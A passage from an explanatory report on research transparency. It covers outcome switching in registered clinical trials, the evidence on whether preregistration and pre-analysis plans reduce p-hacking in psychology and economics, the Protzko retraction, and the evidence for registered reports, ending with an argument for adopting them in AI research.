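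PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for high blood pressure that had resisted other treatment, was a harder case for the Oxford team. In *COMPare*, a companion paper on how researchers responded to the letters, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) quote the trial's researchers as saying that they had registered every outcome they reported before "unblinding", when researchers learn who received which treatment. If so, they could not have picked outcomes because they made a drug look good, even though they settled on them after the trial had begun. Goldacre and colleagues reply that an article should still report changes made after a trial starts. They also found that the registry entries from February and July 2015 listed different outcomes, and that neither list matched the June protocol. A late decision made without seeing the results need not bias a trial, but readers need to know which list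 was the plan and when the researchers adopted it.

The journals also disagreed with the Oxford team about whose job it was to check for outcome switching. The *New England Journal* told the team that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and the register, which the team had found took between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* considered inaccurate entries more of an issue for the people who run the registers. *Annals* said it relied mainly on protocols because register entries were often vague or out of date, but none of its five trials in the study had a public protocol from before the trial began. Current ICMJE guidance makes authors, not editors, responsible for explaining discrepancies between register and journal results. Someone still has to compare the article with the register, and in these cases the editors had left much of that work to others.

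### Outcome switching in recent trials

Recent figures suggest little improvement. In *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, presented at a 2025 congress on peer review, Nelson, Tse and colleagues sampled 434 articles from mid-2024 and found that 17% gave no registration number. They then examined 100 of the trials that did give one and found that 23 were registered after the trial began. Of the 135 primary outcomes in the articles on these trials, 25 (18.5%) disagreed with the register, usually because the register omitted them or listed them as secondary. The authors say that this is not very different from ten years earlier.

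How much outcome switching one finds depends heavily on which version of the registry entry one checks. A 2025 study of 122 trials of Covid-19 drugs, *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19*, found that the primary outcome changed between the first and last versions of the entry in 71% of trials, but between the last version and the article in only 7%. Researchers can revise the entry to match the article before they publish, and an editor who looks only at the current version will miss the change.

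Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, used these version histories to study 54 trials. They judged that 26 (48%) had made a major change to a primary outcome, such as adding, removing or substantially redefining one. Of the 51 trials with any substantive change, 50 recorded it after they had finished collecting data for the primary outcome, and 46 disclosed it in neither the register nor the article. However, some researchers may have decided on a change earlier and updated their entries late. Deciding which changes were major also took some judgement, and the two reviewers initially agreed on 74% of the trials.

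None of these rates shows how often researchers switched outcomes because of the results. Prieto and colleagues stress that a discrepancy alone does not prove bias, though some of the evidence they review points that way. In one set of trials from leading journals, 54 of the 82 major discrepancies with available p-values (66%) favoured a significant result. Another study sampled 600 trials but found a protocol or register entry for only 123, so the other 477 could not be checked. It rated just six of the 123 at high risk of this bias in their primary outcome, which is reassuring only about the trials that could be checked.

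Checking for outcome switching is becoming cheaper. For each of 150 trials, Ying and colleagues used language models to compare the last registry entry from before the trial's start date with the most recent one. The system detected 97% of the outcomes that had changed, and 95% of those it flagged had changed. It cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model. Vague plans remain an obstacle, because 87% of the planned outcomes that the team assessed for completeness lacked at least part of their definition. The system also compares only registry entries, so it would miss a switch that appears only in the journal article. It cannot determine whether a change was justified or whether the researchers had already seen the data, so an editor or regulator still has to ask them and decide how to respond.

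## Preregistration in psychology and economics

Psychologists and economists took up registration several years after medical journals had made it compulsory, and most of them do it by choice. No regulator is involved, and journals don't always compare the plan with the finished article. A preregistration's value therefore depends mainly on what the researchers write in it and whether they follow it.

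### What the forms ask for

Psychologists usually fill in a standard form, such as AsPredicted's eight questions. The main form on OSF, the research-sharing website of the nonprofit Center for Open Science, has 26 items on the hypotheses, sampling plan, variables, design and analysis, according to *Restriction of RDF Through the PRP-QUANT Template* (RDF means "researcher degrees of freedom").

The website then dates the plan. On AsPredicted, nobody can change the plan afterwards, and it shows which co-authors approved it. Simonsohn (2024), who helped design the site, explains in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre-registrations Critique* that its software also flags plans that are too alike and links plans for similar studies registered within days of each other. Without those links, a researcher could register several versions of a plan and show readers only the one that matched the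 results.

The American Economic Association opened a register for randomised trials in 2013. The required fields need little detail, and attaching a pre-analysis plan is optional. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, report that about half of researchers attach one and that nobody vets it. The standard registration statement in an economics article gives the registration number but not whether a plan exists. Psychologists usually take "preregistration" to include an analysis plan, whereas economists can preregister a trial without one.

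### Vague and precise plans

Take the memory course again. Its researchers could register this:

> We predict that the course will improve memory. We will test around 100 students, compare those who took the course with those who did not, and exclude anyone who did not take the test seriously.

Or they could register this:

> We predict that students who take the course will recall more words than those who do not. We will recruit 128 students and randomly assign half to the course. One week after it ends, every student will study the attached list of 40 words for two minutes, wait ten minutes, and write down as many as possible. The only outcome is the number of correct words. We will exclude only students who miss the test. Once testing has finished, we will compare the groups with a two-sided t-test at the 5% level, without control variables.

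Under the vague plan, three memory tests, two definitions of who was serious and the option of controlling for age allow at least 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses. These would overlap, so the chance of at least one false positive would be lower than the 46% for 12 independent tests, but still above 5%. The precise plan comes close to allowing only one analysis, though it doesn't settle whether "cats" is correct when the word on the list was "cat".

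Real registrations vary just as much in how specific their outcomes are. In Brodeur and colleagues' sample, some economists listed outcomes such as "female empowerment" or "business practices", while others named test scores in mathematics and language.

Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues found in *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024) that preregistrations in psychology often lack detail. They had coders judge 300 preregistrations by whether someone could carry out the study from the plan alone. Researchers generally described their variables better than the rest of the study. Van den Akker's thesis, *Preregistration in psychology* (2024), which covers the same project, adds that researchers typically did not describe their hypotheses, statistical models or criteria for drawing conclusions very well.

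Simonsohn thinks the coders were too strict. They marked plans down for not specifying a two-sided test or a 5% cut-off, although nearly everyone in the field uses both. They also gave no credit for details that a plan supplied by citing an earlier paper. The lowest-rated AsPredicted plan scored the equivalent of 8 out of 100, yet it gave a hypothesis (that circling "we" pronouns instead of "I" pronouns improves spatial recall), one outcome, two conditions, an analysis and a target of 130 participants. Simonsohn thinks these details are enough to rule out all four of the liberties in the 2011 simulation. He concedes that the plan had no rule for exclusions and described the analysis unclearly.

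He also wants plans to be short, because a plan is useful only if someone reads it alongside the article. The preregistration for the 300-plan study was 6,247 words long.

Longer preregistration forms seem to leave researchers less freedom. In *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) found that a structured OSF format ruled out more choices than an open-ended one, though not all of them. A 2026 study, *Restriction of Researcher Degrees of Freedom Through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative Template*, found that 103 plans on a newer, more extensive form were more restrictive than 52 on the OSF form. The 29 of those 103 that had been peer reviewed were more restrictive than the rest. But careful researchers may prefer longer forms, which could also explain why plans on those forms are more restrictive.

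The 300-plan study also favoured longer forms, but Simonsohn found a bigger problem with its comparison of OSF and AsPredicted plans. About 85% of the OSF plans came from a contest that paid researchers $1,000 for publishing a preregistered study. The organisers screened those plans for detail and let researchers revise the inadequate ones, whereas the AsPredicted plans came from ordinary published papers.

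### Registering the code

*Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking* (Röseler, 2025) shows that a careful description in words doesn't fully prevent p-hacking, even for an analysis as simple as a correlation, unless researchers also register the analysis code. For example, a plan to correlate sleep with memory may leave open whether to use the raw values or their ranks, or how to handle a participant who left one night blank, which researchers have to decide when they write the code.

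Researchers can write the analysis script before they have any data by testing it on simulated data. The statistician Andrew Gelman recommends this in *Why I like preregistration* (2025). He simulates data from an imagined world in which the effect he wants to study exists, then tries out his analysis on them. He likes preregistration because it makes him do this, and says his reasons have nothing to do with p-hacking. A script that runs on simulated data is also ready to register, but registering it fixes only the calculation, so a researcher could still drop participants from the data file before running it.

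### Whether researchers follow their plans

Van den Akker and colleagues also compared the 300 plans with the resulting papers. Undisclosed deviations were frequent, mainly in how the researchers collected data, which statistical model they used and whom they excluded. The coders found no improvement over time.

Studies of smaller samples found similar results. *Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science*. All but two deviated from the plan, and only one disclosed every deviation. The 2026 study of forms found undeclared deviations in 14 of 19 articles. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four manuscripts (28% of the sample) either followed the plan or disclosed every change.

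Peter Clayson and his team studied preregistration in EEG research, which records electrical activity in the brain and gives analysts an especially large number of choices. They found 385 preregistrations and registered reports, of which 92 had so far led to published papers. They compared each paper with its plan on eight points, from the research question to the statistical methods. Only 15 of the 92 papers (16%) followed their plans fully, and on average the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. The other 293 studies may include unfinished work and null results that nobody wrote up.

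Clayson thinks busy researchers neglect to report small changes that they don't expect to affect the result, and he doesn't suspect fraud. *Comparing dream to reality* also warns against treating a deviation as proof of p-hacking, since following a bad plan exactly would be poor statistical judgement. Unreported changes are still a problem because readers who see the word "preregistered" will assume that the researchers followed their plan unless the article mentions a deviation.

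Researchers have a reason not to report changes to their plans. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of psychologists who had never preregistered worried that deviating from a plan would make their study less credible. Among those who had preregistered, 17% said they had experienced this problem. If reviewers penalise authors for honestly listing deviations, authors will learn not to list them.

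When a study's plan is public, readers can compare it with the article and catch departures that the article doesn't disclose. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, discusses a psychology article about pledges whose abstract called the study "pre-registered". A plan did exist, but the article's statistical evidence did not come from it, and the article did not mention this.

### The Protzko retraction

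An embarrassing mismatch involved some of the best-known advocates of preregistration. In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They reported that new findings replicated at a high rate when laboratories used rigorous practices, including preregistration, and said they had preregistered their own analyses. Protzko's coauthors included the head of the Center for Open Science and a member of Data Colada, the blog where Simonsohn published his critique.

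Critics soon asked where the paper's preregistration was. *Of course it's preregistered. Just give me a sec* (2023) describes a search for it in the project's files. A 2018 document described an analysis that appears in the paper's appendix, and a 2019 document listed exploratory analyses that the paper did not include. Neither appeared to cover the paper's main analysis of replicability. The notebooks with the main results were added about a year after the second document. When Joseph Bak-Coleman, one of the critics, emailed the authors, they replied but could not say whether the analyses matched a preregistration.

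Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer then submitted a formal critique, and the journal retracted the paper in 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. The retraction notice cited the missing preregistration and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The project was originally meant to study the "decline effect", the tendency of some findings to shrink when researchers repeat them.

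Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the investigation, wrote about it in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The paper also said that the authors had preregistered their pilot studies, but Hullman could find only a handful of the plans. Before publication, two reviewers complained that the paper revealed too little about the pilots, but the journal published it anyway. Gelman commented under Hullman's post that many published papers have similar faults and that journals rarely retract them.

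The retraction shows that a false claim of preregistration can get past expert authors, reviewers and editors if none of them opens the plan. In this case, outsiders who had the time eventually opened it. The retraction doesn't show that the individual findings were false or that rigorous methods fail.

### Positive results in psychology

If preregistration reduces p-hacking, preregistered studies should report fewer positive results and smaller effects than other studies. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues tested this with 193 preregistered studies that had won either a contest prize or a journal badge for preregistration. They matched each one with a non-preregistered study from the same year that cited similar literature.

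The preregistered studies found support for 69% of their hypotheses on average, and 68% of results in the other studies were positive. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.29 in the preregistered studies and 0.36 in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sample sizes differed more clearly, averaging 960 in the preregistered studies and 537 in the others. A few very large studies pull up both averages, but the medians, 216 and 116, show the same pattern. In 55% of the preregistered studies, researchers had calculated how many participants they needed, compared with 23% of the others. Many preregistration forms ask for this calculation, which may have prompted some researchers to do it.

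Earlier work had found a difference in positive results between preregistered studies and other articles. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) compared preregistered studies with a random sample of 900 psychology articles, and Toth and colleagues (2021) compared preregistered studies mostly with articles from the same journal issues.

| Comparison | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, others | What the researchers counted |
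|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% | First result on the main question |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% | All formally stated hypotheses |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | 69% | 68% | All hypotheses, stated formally or not |

The preregistered studies in Schäfer and Schwarz's sample and in van den Akker and colleagues' sample had similar rates of positive results (64% and 69%). The comparison groups differed more (79% and 68%). This may be partly because Schäfer and Schwarz counted only each article's main result, which authors and journals most want to be positive, while van den Akker and colleagues also counted minor results. Matching by topic may also have removed differences between areas of psychology that remain in a random sample.

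The two earlier studies included registered reports, in which null results are more likely to be published, but Van den Akker and colleagues excluded them. This difference could explain some of the disagreement over positive results, but not that over effect sizes. Schäfer and Schwarz found a median effect of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in the others. Within their preregistered group, effects averaged 0.18 in registered reports and 0.22 in ordinary preregistrations, so the ordinary ones had small effects too.

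The newer study also does not rule out a substantial benefit. Given a 68% rate in the comparison group, its 99% confidence interval is consistent with a rate of about 55% to 79% in preregistered studies. The drop could therefore be almost as large as the 15 points in Schäfer and Schwarz's data.

The share of positive results is also an ambiguous measure, because larger samples detect more real effects. Suppose half of all hypotheses are true, and preregistration both raises power from 50% to 80% and cuts the false-positive rate from 20% to 5%. The share of positive results would rise from 35% to 42.5%, and the share of those positives that are true would rise from 71% to 94%. Preregistration would seem to have failed if judged by the share of positive results, even though research had become much more reliable. Van den Akker and colleagues still found no difference after adjusting for sample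 size, so they doubt that sample size explains much.

### Registration and analysis plans in economics

Economists can preregister a trial without a pre-analysis plan, so it is possible to compare registration alone with registration plus a plan. Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. Researchers had preregistered 83 of the trials, 44 with a pre-analysis plan and 39 without.

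Their main method is to look for an excess of results just past the threshold for significance. Each result has a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and a value of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. Without selection, the number of results should change smoothly around 1.96. If there are too many just above it and too few just below, then either researchers have been adjusting their analyses to get past 1.96 or journals have been rejecting papers that fell short, but the method cannot distinguish between the two.

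Among test statistics between 1.46 and 2.46, those from preregistered trials were only about two percentage points less likely to be significant than those from other trials, and the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.45). Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that journals were 1.65 times as likely to publish a significant result as a non-significant one if the trial was preregistered, and 1.67 times as likely if it was not.

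A trial counted as preregistered if it was registered before it ended, so some researchers could have seen early data before registering. Under a stricter rule that required registration before the trial began, only 29 articles qualified, but the pile-up remained.

Pre-analysis plans did seem to matter. Among preregistered trials, the share of near-threshold results that were statistically significant was about ten percentage points lower in trials with a plan than in those without one. Significant results were an estimated 1.38 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones when trials had a plan, compared with 2.09 times when they did not.

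This fits the idea that a registration works only if it is detailed, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The trials with plans did better than those with a bare registration, but near the threshold they did not differ significantly from trials with no preregistration. The difference may therefore be due as much to something unusual about the 39 bare registrations as to any benefit of plans. It also disappeared at the 10% significance threshold. When Brodeur and colleagues separated registrations with specific outcomes from those with vague ones, they found no clear link between specificity and p-hacking at the 5% threshold.

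They had not preregistered this part of their own study. They added it after suggestions from colleagues, and they label it exploratory.

About a third of the estimates in the preregistered articles used outcomes that the registration did not mention, and eight of the 83 articles contained no registered outcomes. Articles with a plan did not contain significantly more tests than articles without one.

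### A registry that reviews its plans

Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities, shows a wider gap in positive results than any of the three psychology comparisons above. In 2012 Jim Kennedy and Caroline Watt set up a registry at the University of Edinburgh that is much stricter than AsPredicted or OSF. To register a confirmatory study, researchers must specify details such as exclusion rules and whether each test is one- or two-sided. The registry's administrators review the plan and have asked for revisions to almost every submission. Once testing starts, researchers cannot change or withdraw the plan.

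In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) compared 38 registered confirmatory studies with 71 unregistered papers from the same journals and period. The registered studies supported 16 of their 100 hypotheses, and the unregistered papers supported 95 of 204 (46.6%). Because one experiment can test several hypotheses, Wiseman and Watt also counted experiments, and found at least one supported hypothesis in 33% of the registered experiments and 63% of the others.

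Parapsychology is a useful test case because most scientists think all its hypotheses are false. If they are right, every significant result is some kind of error, and a lower success rate is an improvement. But chance alone should then produce about 5% positive results, and even the registered studies had 16%. Wiseman and Watt point out that preregistration doesn't fix other flaws, such as poor randomisation or participants picking up the answer through their ordinary senses.

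Another 15 confirmatory studies on the registry had no posted results, but they are unlikely to explain the gap. Even if they tested as many hypotheses each as the others and every hypothesis was supported, the registered success rate would be only about 40%. Publication bias is a more serious complication, because the registry includes results that no journal has published, while the comparison group consists entirely of published papers. Some of the difference may come from null results that unregistered researchers never published, rather than from p-hacking.

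Wiseman and Watt suggest that review and permanence make this registry effective, which would explain why van den Akker and colleagues saw no difference on registries that lack them. That is plausible, but the two studies also differ in subject matter, comparison groups and how likely their hypotheses were to be true. Watt also helped create the registry, and all the analyses were exploratory.

### Who chooses to preregister

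None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to preregister, so none can show whether preregistration had an effect. Researchers who preregister may be more conscientious, and might have used larger samples and done less p-hacking anyway. That would make preregistration look more effective than it is. It could also look less effective than it is if researchers preregister mainly when they are confident of a positive result, because their high success rate would hide any reduction in false positives.

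Adjusting for known differences helps only partly. Brodeur and colleagues found that trials in the top five economics journals were 25 percentage points more likely to be preregistered, and they adjusted for the journal and several author characteristics. They could not measure how careful the authors were or how much a sponsor wanted a positive result.

Self-selection also makes it hard to predict what would happen if journals made plans compulsory. The economists who attached a plan did so voluntarily, and some presumably wanted to limit their own choices in the analysis. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the link between plans and credibility might not hold under a mandate, since researchers who see the plan as paperwork could submit a vague one.

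## Registered reports: review before the results exist

Psychologists and economists usually preregister their plans without outside review, and a well-preregistered study that finds no effect may still never be published. Registered reports address both problems by moving peer review and the decision to publish ahead of the results.

### The two stages

Suppose Ruth wants to publish her study of the memory course as a registered report. To begin Stage 1, she sends a journal an introduction, a detailed plan and any pilot data. Under one journal's *Registered Reports Guidelines*, reviewers judge whether the question is important, the hypotheses are plausible, the methods are sound and feasible, and the plan is detailed enough for another team to repeat the study exactly.

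Reviewers also look for outcome-neutral tests, which check that a study can test its hypothesis, whichever way the result turns out. For instance, if nearly every student remembered all 40 words on Ruth's list, the course could not raise their scores, so she might specify that the average must be below 35. She might also add a positive control, a comparison that should show a difference if the memory test works, such as giving some extra students twice as long to study the list.

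The journal can reject the plan, ask Ruth to revise it or give her in-principle acceptance. Once she has that acceptance, she runs the study. At the *Journal of Consumer Research*, the final paper should rest only on data that the researchers collect and analyse as the accepted draft specifies, and any data they collected earlier go in an appendix (JCR, 2026).

Ruth adds her results and discussion and returns the paper for Stage 2 review, often by the same reviewers. Peer Community in Registered Reports, a reviewing service run by researchers, reports that three of the four Stage 1 reviewers of a study of esports players returned for Stage 2. They needed one round and made only minor requests.

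Stage 2 reviewers assess whether the researchers kept their commitments, clearly separated planned from unplanned analyses, and interpreted the findings accurately (Nosek, 2022, *NSF Science of Science Proposal*). They are not allowed to consider whether the results are positive, interesting or in line with the hypotheses.

The journal could still reject Ruth's paper if she tested 70 students after promising 128, if the scores failed her outcome-neutral tests, or if she insisted on a conclusion that the data did not support. It could not reject the paper because the course made no difference, or because a reviewer no longer liked the word list that everyone had approved at Stage 1.

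### What the promise adds to a dated plan

Ordinary preregistration doesn't remove the reward for positive results. If Ruth posts her plan on AsPredicted and the course has no effect, she still has to find a journal that will print a null result, so she has a reason to bend the plan or abandon the paper. With in-principle acceptance, a null result is as publishable as a positive one. Departing from the plan becomes the main way to lose the publication, and the reviewers who approved the plan are well placed to notice.

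Review at this point can also improve the study, because reviewers can suggest repairs while there is still time to make them. In the usual system, they can only point out what went wrong, as the psychologist Sarah Schiavone says in the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). Reviewers of a registered report could even prevent pre-hacking, such as the drug company's choice of a sugar pill as its placebo, if they know the field as well as the company does.

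William Brady, a social psychologist, benefited in both ways. During the 2024 US presidential election, he and his colleagues used three algorithms to alter the feeds of 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky for eight weeks. They had to hire a software engineer and run something like a start-up for a year. Brady told *Nature*, which published the study, that only the guarantee of publication made this feasible. Reviewers' comments also led the team to study existing Bluesky users instead of recruiting new volunteers, because existing users had a real interest in what happened there.

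The promise to publish doesn't remove every incentive to find a positive result. It binds only the journal, so a researcher who dislikes the result can still withdraw the paper. Citations also still favour positive findings. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, found that articles with more positive findings had higher citation rates, among both registered reports and standard articles.

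### From parapsychology to *Nature*

The idea of reviewing studies before their results exist is older than the replication crisis. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, describe an early version from the 1970s, when the parapsychologist Martin Johnson ran a journal that reviewed studies before the researchers collected their data. Few people outside parapsychology noticed.

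The neuroscientist Chris Chambers introduced the modern format at the journal *Cortex* in 2013. A year later, Brian Nosek and Daniël Lakens published a special issue of 14 registered reports, all replications of well-known findings in social psychology. By June 2021, the Center for Open Science had counted 295 journals that offered the format, most of them in neuroscience and the social and behavioural sciences.

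Peer Community in Registered Reports reviews studies independently of journals. Its editors, called recommenders, organise both stages of review and decide whether to recommend the study, and each recommendation comes with a list of journals that the researchers may approach. It also publishes a rating of how sure readers can be that the researchers had not seen the data when they wrote the plan. It assigns Level 6 when no part of the data exists before in-principle acceptance. A replication of a study that used nanoparticles to detect copper inside cells got this rating in July 2024. That month, a planned meta-analysis of anxiety and fear learning got Level 3, meaning the researchers had already downloaded or received some of the data but certified that they had not looked at any of it.

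These ratings refine AsPredicted's opening question, which is whether any data exist yet. Level 3 still depends on the researchers' honesty, and Level 6 does too to some extent, since a dishonest team could run an experiment in secret before proposing it. But that team would then have to defend its finished design to reviewers, and any change they demanded would mean running the experiment again.

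*Nature* began inviting registered reports in 2023, at first only in cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences. Brady's was the first it published in full. In June 2026 the publisher announced, in *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (2026), that the journal would accept them in every field it covers.

### Fewer positive results, better ratings

The most striking evidence for the format comes from *An Excess of Positive Results*, in which Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology, published by November 2018, with a random sample of 152 standard articles that tested hypotheses. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the registered reports.

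The 96% would be hard to believe even without the comparison. If every hypothesis that psychologists tested were true and every test had 80% power, only 80% of the results would be positive. Most of the failures must have gone unpublished or been turned into positive results. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias or fewer false positives plausibly explains part of the difference.

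The 44% is well below the 69% that van den Akker and colleagues found for preregistered studies, in a sample that excluded registered reports. They counted every hypothesis, whereas Scheel and colleagues counted only the first in each article. That difference probably doesn't explain the gap, because the first hypothesis is often the one researchers most want to confirm. The comparison suggests that review and guaranteed publication have an effect beyond that of a dated plan alone, although nobody matched the two samples by topic or type of study.

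O'Mahony's doctoral thesis did use matching, pairing each of 170 registered reports, from psychology, health research and related fields, with two standard articles. The registered reports supported fewer of their hypotheses, more often had shared data and materials, and scored better on some signs of careful method. O'Mahony also examined 12 articles of each kind for HARKing and found some evidence of it in the standard articles and none in the registered reports. With only 12 articles in each group, that result needs replication, as O'Mahony acknowledges.

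A low rate of positive results would not be much of an improvement if registered reports were dull or badly done. To compare their quality with that of other papers, Courtney Soderberg, Tim Errington and colleagues asked 353 researchers to review 29 published registered reports and 57 comparison articles. About half the comparison articles had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the rest were on similar topics in the same journals. Each reviewer assessed one registered report and one matched article, in random order. They rated the question and methods on eight criteria before reading the results, then rated the analysis and findings on seven criteria and the whole paper on four.

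On average, the registered reports scored higher than the ordinary articles on all 19 criteria. The differences were substantial for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality. They were slight for the novelty of the question and for whether the findings would inspire new research, and the data there are also consistent with a small advantage for the ordinary articles. The study therefore gives little support to the worry that only safe, unoriginal work passes Stage 1. However, it measured opinions of quality and did not test whether the findings are correct. The Center for Open Science, where Errington works, promotes the format.

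### Other reasons for the difference

Registered reports might have fewer positive results because many of them are replications, as all 14 in the 2014 special issue were. This could explain much of the gap, since Tyner and colleagues found that about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences replicated. A sample made up entirely of replications would therefore have a success rate not far above 44%. But replications fail that often partly because the original literature contains too many false or exaggerated positives. If a large share of registered reports are replications, the 52-point gap is a poor estimate of how the format affects original research, but the 96% is still no more credible.

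Another possibility is that researchers use the format for riskier hypotheses. If publication is certain, they have less to lose by testing an idea they half expect to fail. Journals encourage this to some extent. According to JCR, registered reports are most common where an effect could plausibly go in either direction, where two theories make competing predictions, or where the exact size of an effect matters. In all these cases, a result can be informative without confirming anybody's hypothesis.

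The arithmetic limits how much of the gap riskier hypotheses can explain. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the share of positive results is

0.80π + 0.05(1 − π),

where π is again the share of hypotheses that are true. A rate of 44% means that about 52% of the hypotheses were true, which is a believable figure for a field that tests uncertain ideas. No value of π gives 96%. Even if the standard articles had tested nothing but true hypotheses, their rate would have been 80%, so at least 16 of the 52 points must have another source. Higher power in the standard articles would shrink that remainder, but typical psychology studies have had small samples.

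Self-selection is harder to deal with, as it is for ordinary preregistration, because careful researchers may prefer registered reports. Soderberg and colleagues partly addressed this by including other articles by the same lead authors, and O'Mahony found few differences in the seniority, nationality or number of authors. Neither check is complete, because a researcher who writes both kinds of article may save the registered report for the project with the clearest question and the best design, and seniority is a weak guide to how carefully someone works.

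Julia Bottesini, another of Soderberg's coauthors, suggests that the format itself selects better papers, because reviewers who have no results to look at must judge the question and the method. If so, a journal that switched to registered reports would publish better research even if no researcher changed how they worked.

### What became of the randomised trial

A randomised trial could separate these explanations. In 2022 the Center for Open Science proposed working with journals to run one under realistic conditions. The US National Science Foundation backed the trial with $750,000 for September 2022 to August 2026, according to NSF's *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format*.

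The single large trial never launched. In a September 2026 post, *What is in the Registered Revisions Meta Trial Development and Pilot Report?*, Haber blames journals' incentives, the inflexibility of a single design and the difficulty of coordinating many journals. The project turned to a smaller intervention called Registered Revisions, which Haber, Errington and colleagues had described in *Assessing the effects of a precommitment policy applied during peer review* (2024). It applies when the reviewers of an ordinary article ask for new data or analyses. The authors write a plan for the extra work, and editors who approve the plan promise to accept the article whatever the new results show.

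Each journal runs its own experiment, randomly assigning eligible articles to this procedure or to normal review, and the Center combines the results. Seven journals took part in a pilot. By 31 May 2025, according to the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*, 141 authors had agreed to take part, the journals had randomised 24 manuscripts, and five had reached a final decision. This is enough to show that the procedure is workable, but far too few manuscripts to measure its effects. The main outcome is the time from submission to decision, and the project also tracks how often authors report null results.

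Even a large success would be only indirect evidence for registered reports. By the time reviewers ask for a new analysis, the authors have already designed the study, seen its main results and decided they were worth submitting. A promise made then comes too late to prevent any p-hacking in the first draft or the loss of null results that nobody wrote up.

*Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports*, from the Center for Open Science, describes a more direct test that the same grant also supports. It uses the Global Flourishing Study, a five-year survey of about 240,000 people in 22 countries. Researchers can get each year's data early if they submit either a preregistration or a registered report, and the Center randomly assigns those who join the trial to one of the two. Because both groups write a plan on the same form, the comparison could show what journal review and the promise of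 publication add. But researchers in the registered-report group may give up on that route if it isn't working, and they can get the data before any journal has accepted their plan. Both would make the groups more alike and could hide a real effect.

### Delay and exploration

The most common practical complaint is delay, because researchers have to wait for reviewers before they can start. According to *Nature*, each stage typically takes several rounds of review. The decisions listed by Peer Community in Registered Reports for July 2024 give some idea of the wait.

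| Study | Submitted | Accepted in principle | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication of the nanoparticle sensor | 29 November 2023 | 22 July 2024 | 34 weeks |
| Memory for words that people generate themselves | 1 February 2024 | 22 July 2024 | 25 weeks |
| Effects of images that people do not consciously see | 2 March 2024 | 22 July 2024 | 20 weeks |
| Meta-analysis of anxiety and fear learning | 15 March 2024 | 12 July 2024 | 17 weeks |

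These times include the weeks authors spent on revisions, and four studies are not a representative sample. Still, a doctoral student with three years of funding could lose several months before testing any participants. The service lets authors book a slot by sending a short outline first and the full plan on an agreed date. It closes to new submissions for two months each summer.

Defenders reply that authors recover the time later, because with in-principle acceptance they don't have to take a finished paper from one journal to the next. The Center for Open Science makes this argument but admits that there is no strong evidence either way. Its trial with the flourishing survey is partly meant to provide some. Brady found that the detailed planning made the experiment run more smoothly, and now tells students to imagine that they are writing a registered report.

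Some researchers also object that the format suits exploratory work badly. The data may not match what the plan assumed. Brady's team, for example, found far fewer "toxic" posters than they had expected, and *Nature* acknowledges that authors can struggle with being locked into an analysis. The usual answer is that authors may add any analysis at Stage 2 if they label it as unplanned. This helps when a study produces a surprise, but not when research starts without a hypothesis. JCR advises against the format for speculative questions, where some of the possible results would be uninformative, and expects registered reports to remain a very small share of its papers.

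*Nature* now accepts plans for gathering large data sets or comparing scientific methods. Such projects may have no hypothesis to test. Reviewers approve the question and the method, and the journal promises to publish whatever the results. Publication bias is still a danger in this work, so the promise has some value even when there is no success criterion to set in advance.

### The case against registered reports in AI

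In a column for *AI Magazine*, the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen tried to explain why his field had ignored registered reports. He checked the submission guidelines of the 20 highest-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share both code and data, but none offered registered reports, and he could not find any registered report on AI elsewhere.

Gundersen says the format is no use in any field for pure theory or for work that is still looking for a hypothesis. His other reasons are more specific to AI. AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which have one deadline and one round of review, with no room for a second stage. If a conference accepted plans in one cycle and finished papers in the next, authors who missed the later deadline would leave the conference with descriptions of experiments but no results. AI researchers also compete to be first with a new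 idea, and Gundersen thinks that while an idea is new, publishing quickly matters more than evaluating it rigorously. A public, dated plan would at least establish who had the idea first, although it would also reveal the idea to faster rivals.

Gundersen then considers several arguments that AI doesn't need registered reports, and rejects them all. He says that most AI research is experimental rather than theoretical, citing his earlier survey, which classed 81% of papers at top conferences as experimental. He also disputes that the field is already rigorous enough, citing researchers who could not reproduce many recent results on recommender systems, and others who found that several supposed improvements to a well-known type of image generator were not improvements. The growing number of teams may make matters worse by increasing the pressure to publish only the most impressive results.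 He concludes that he cannot make a case against the format and that AI journals should support it.

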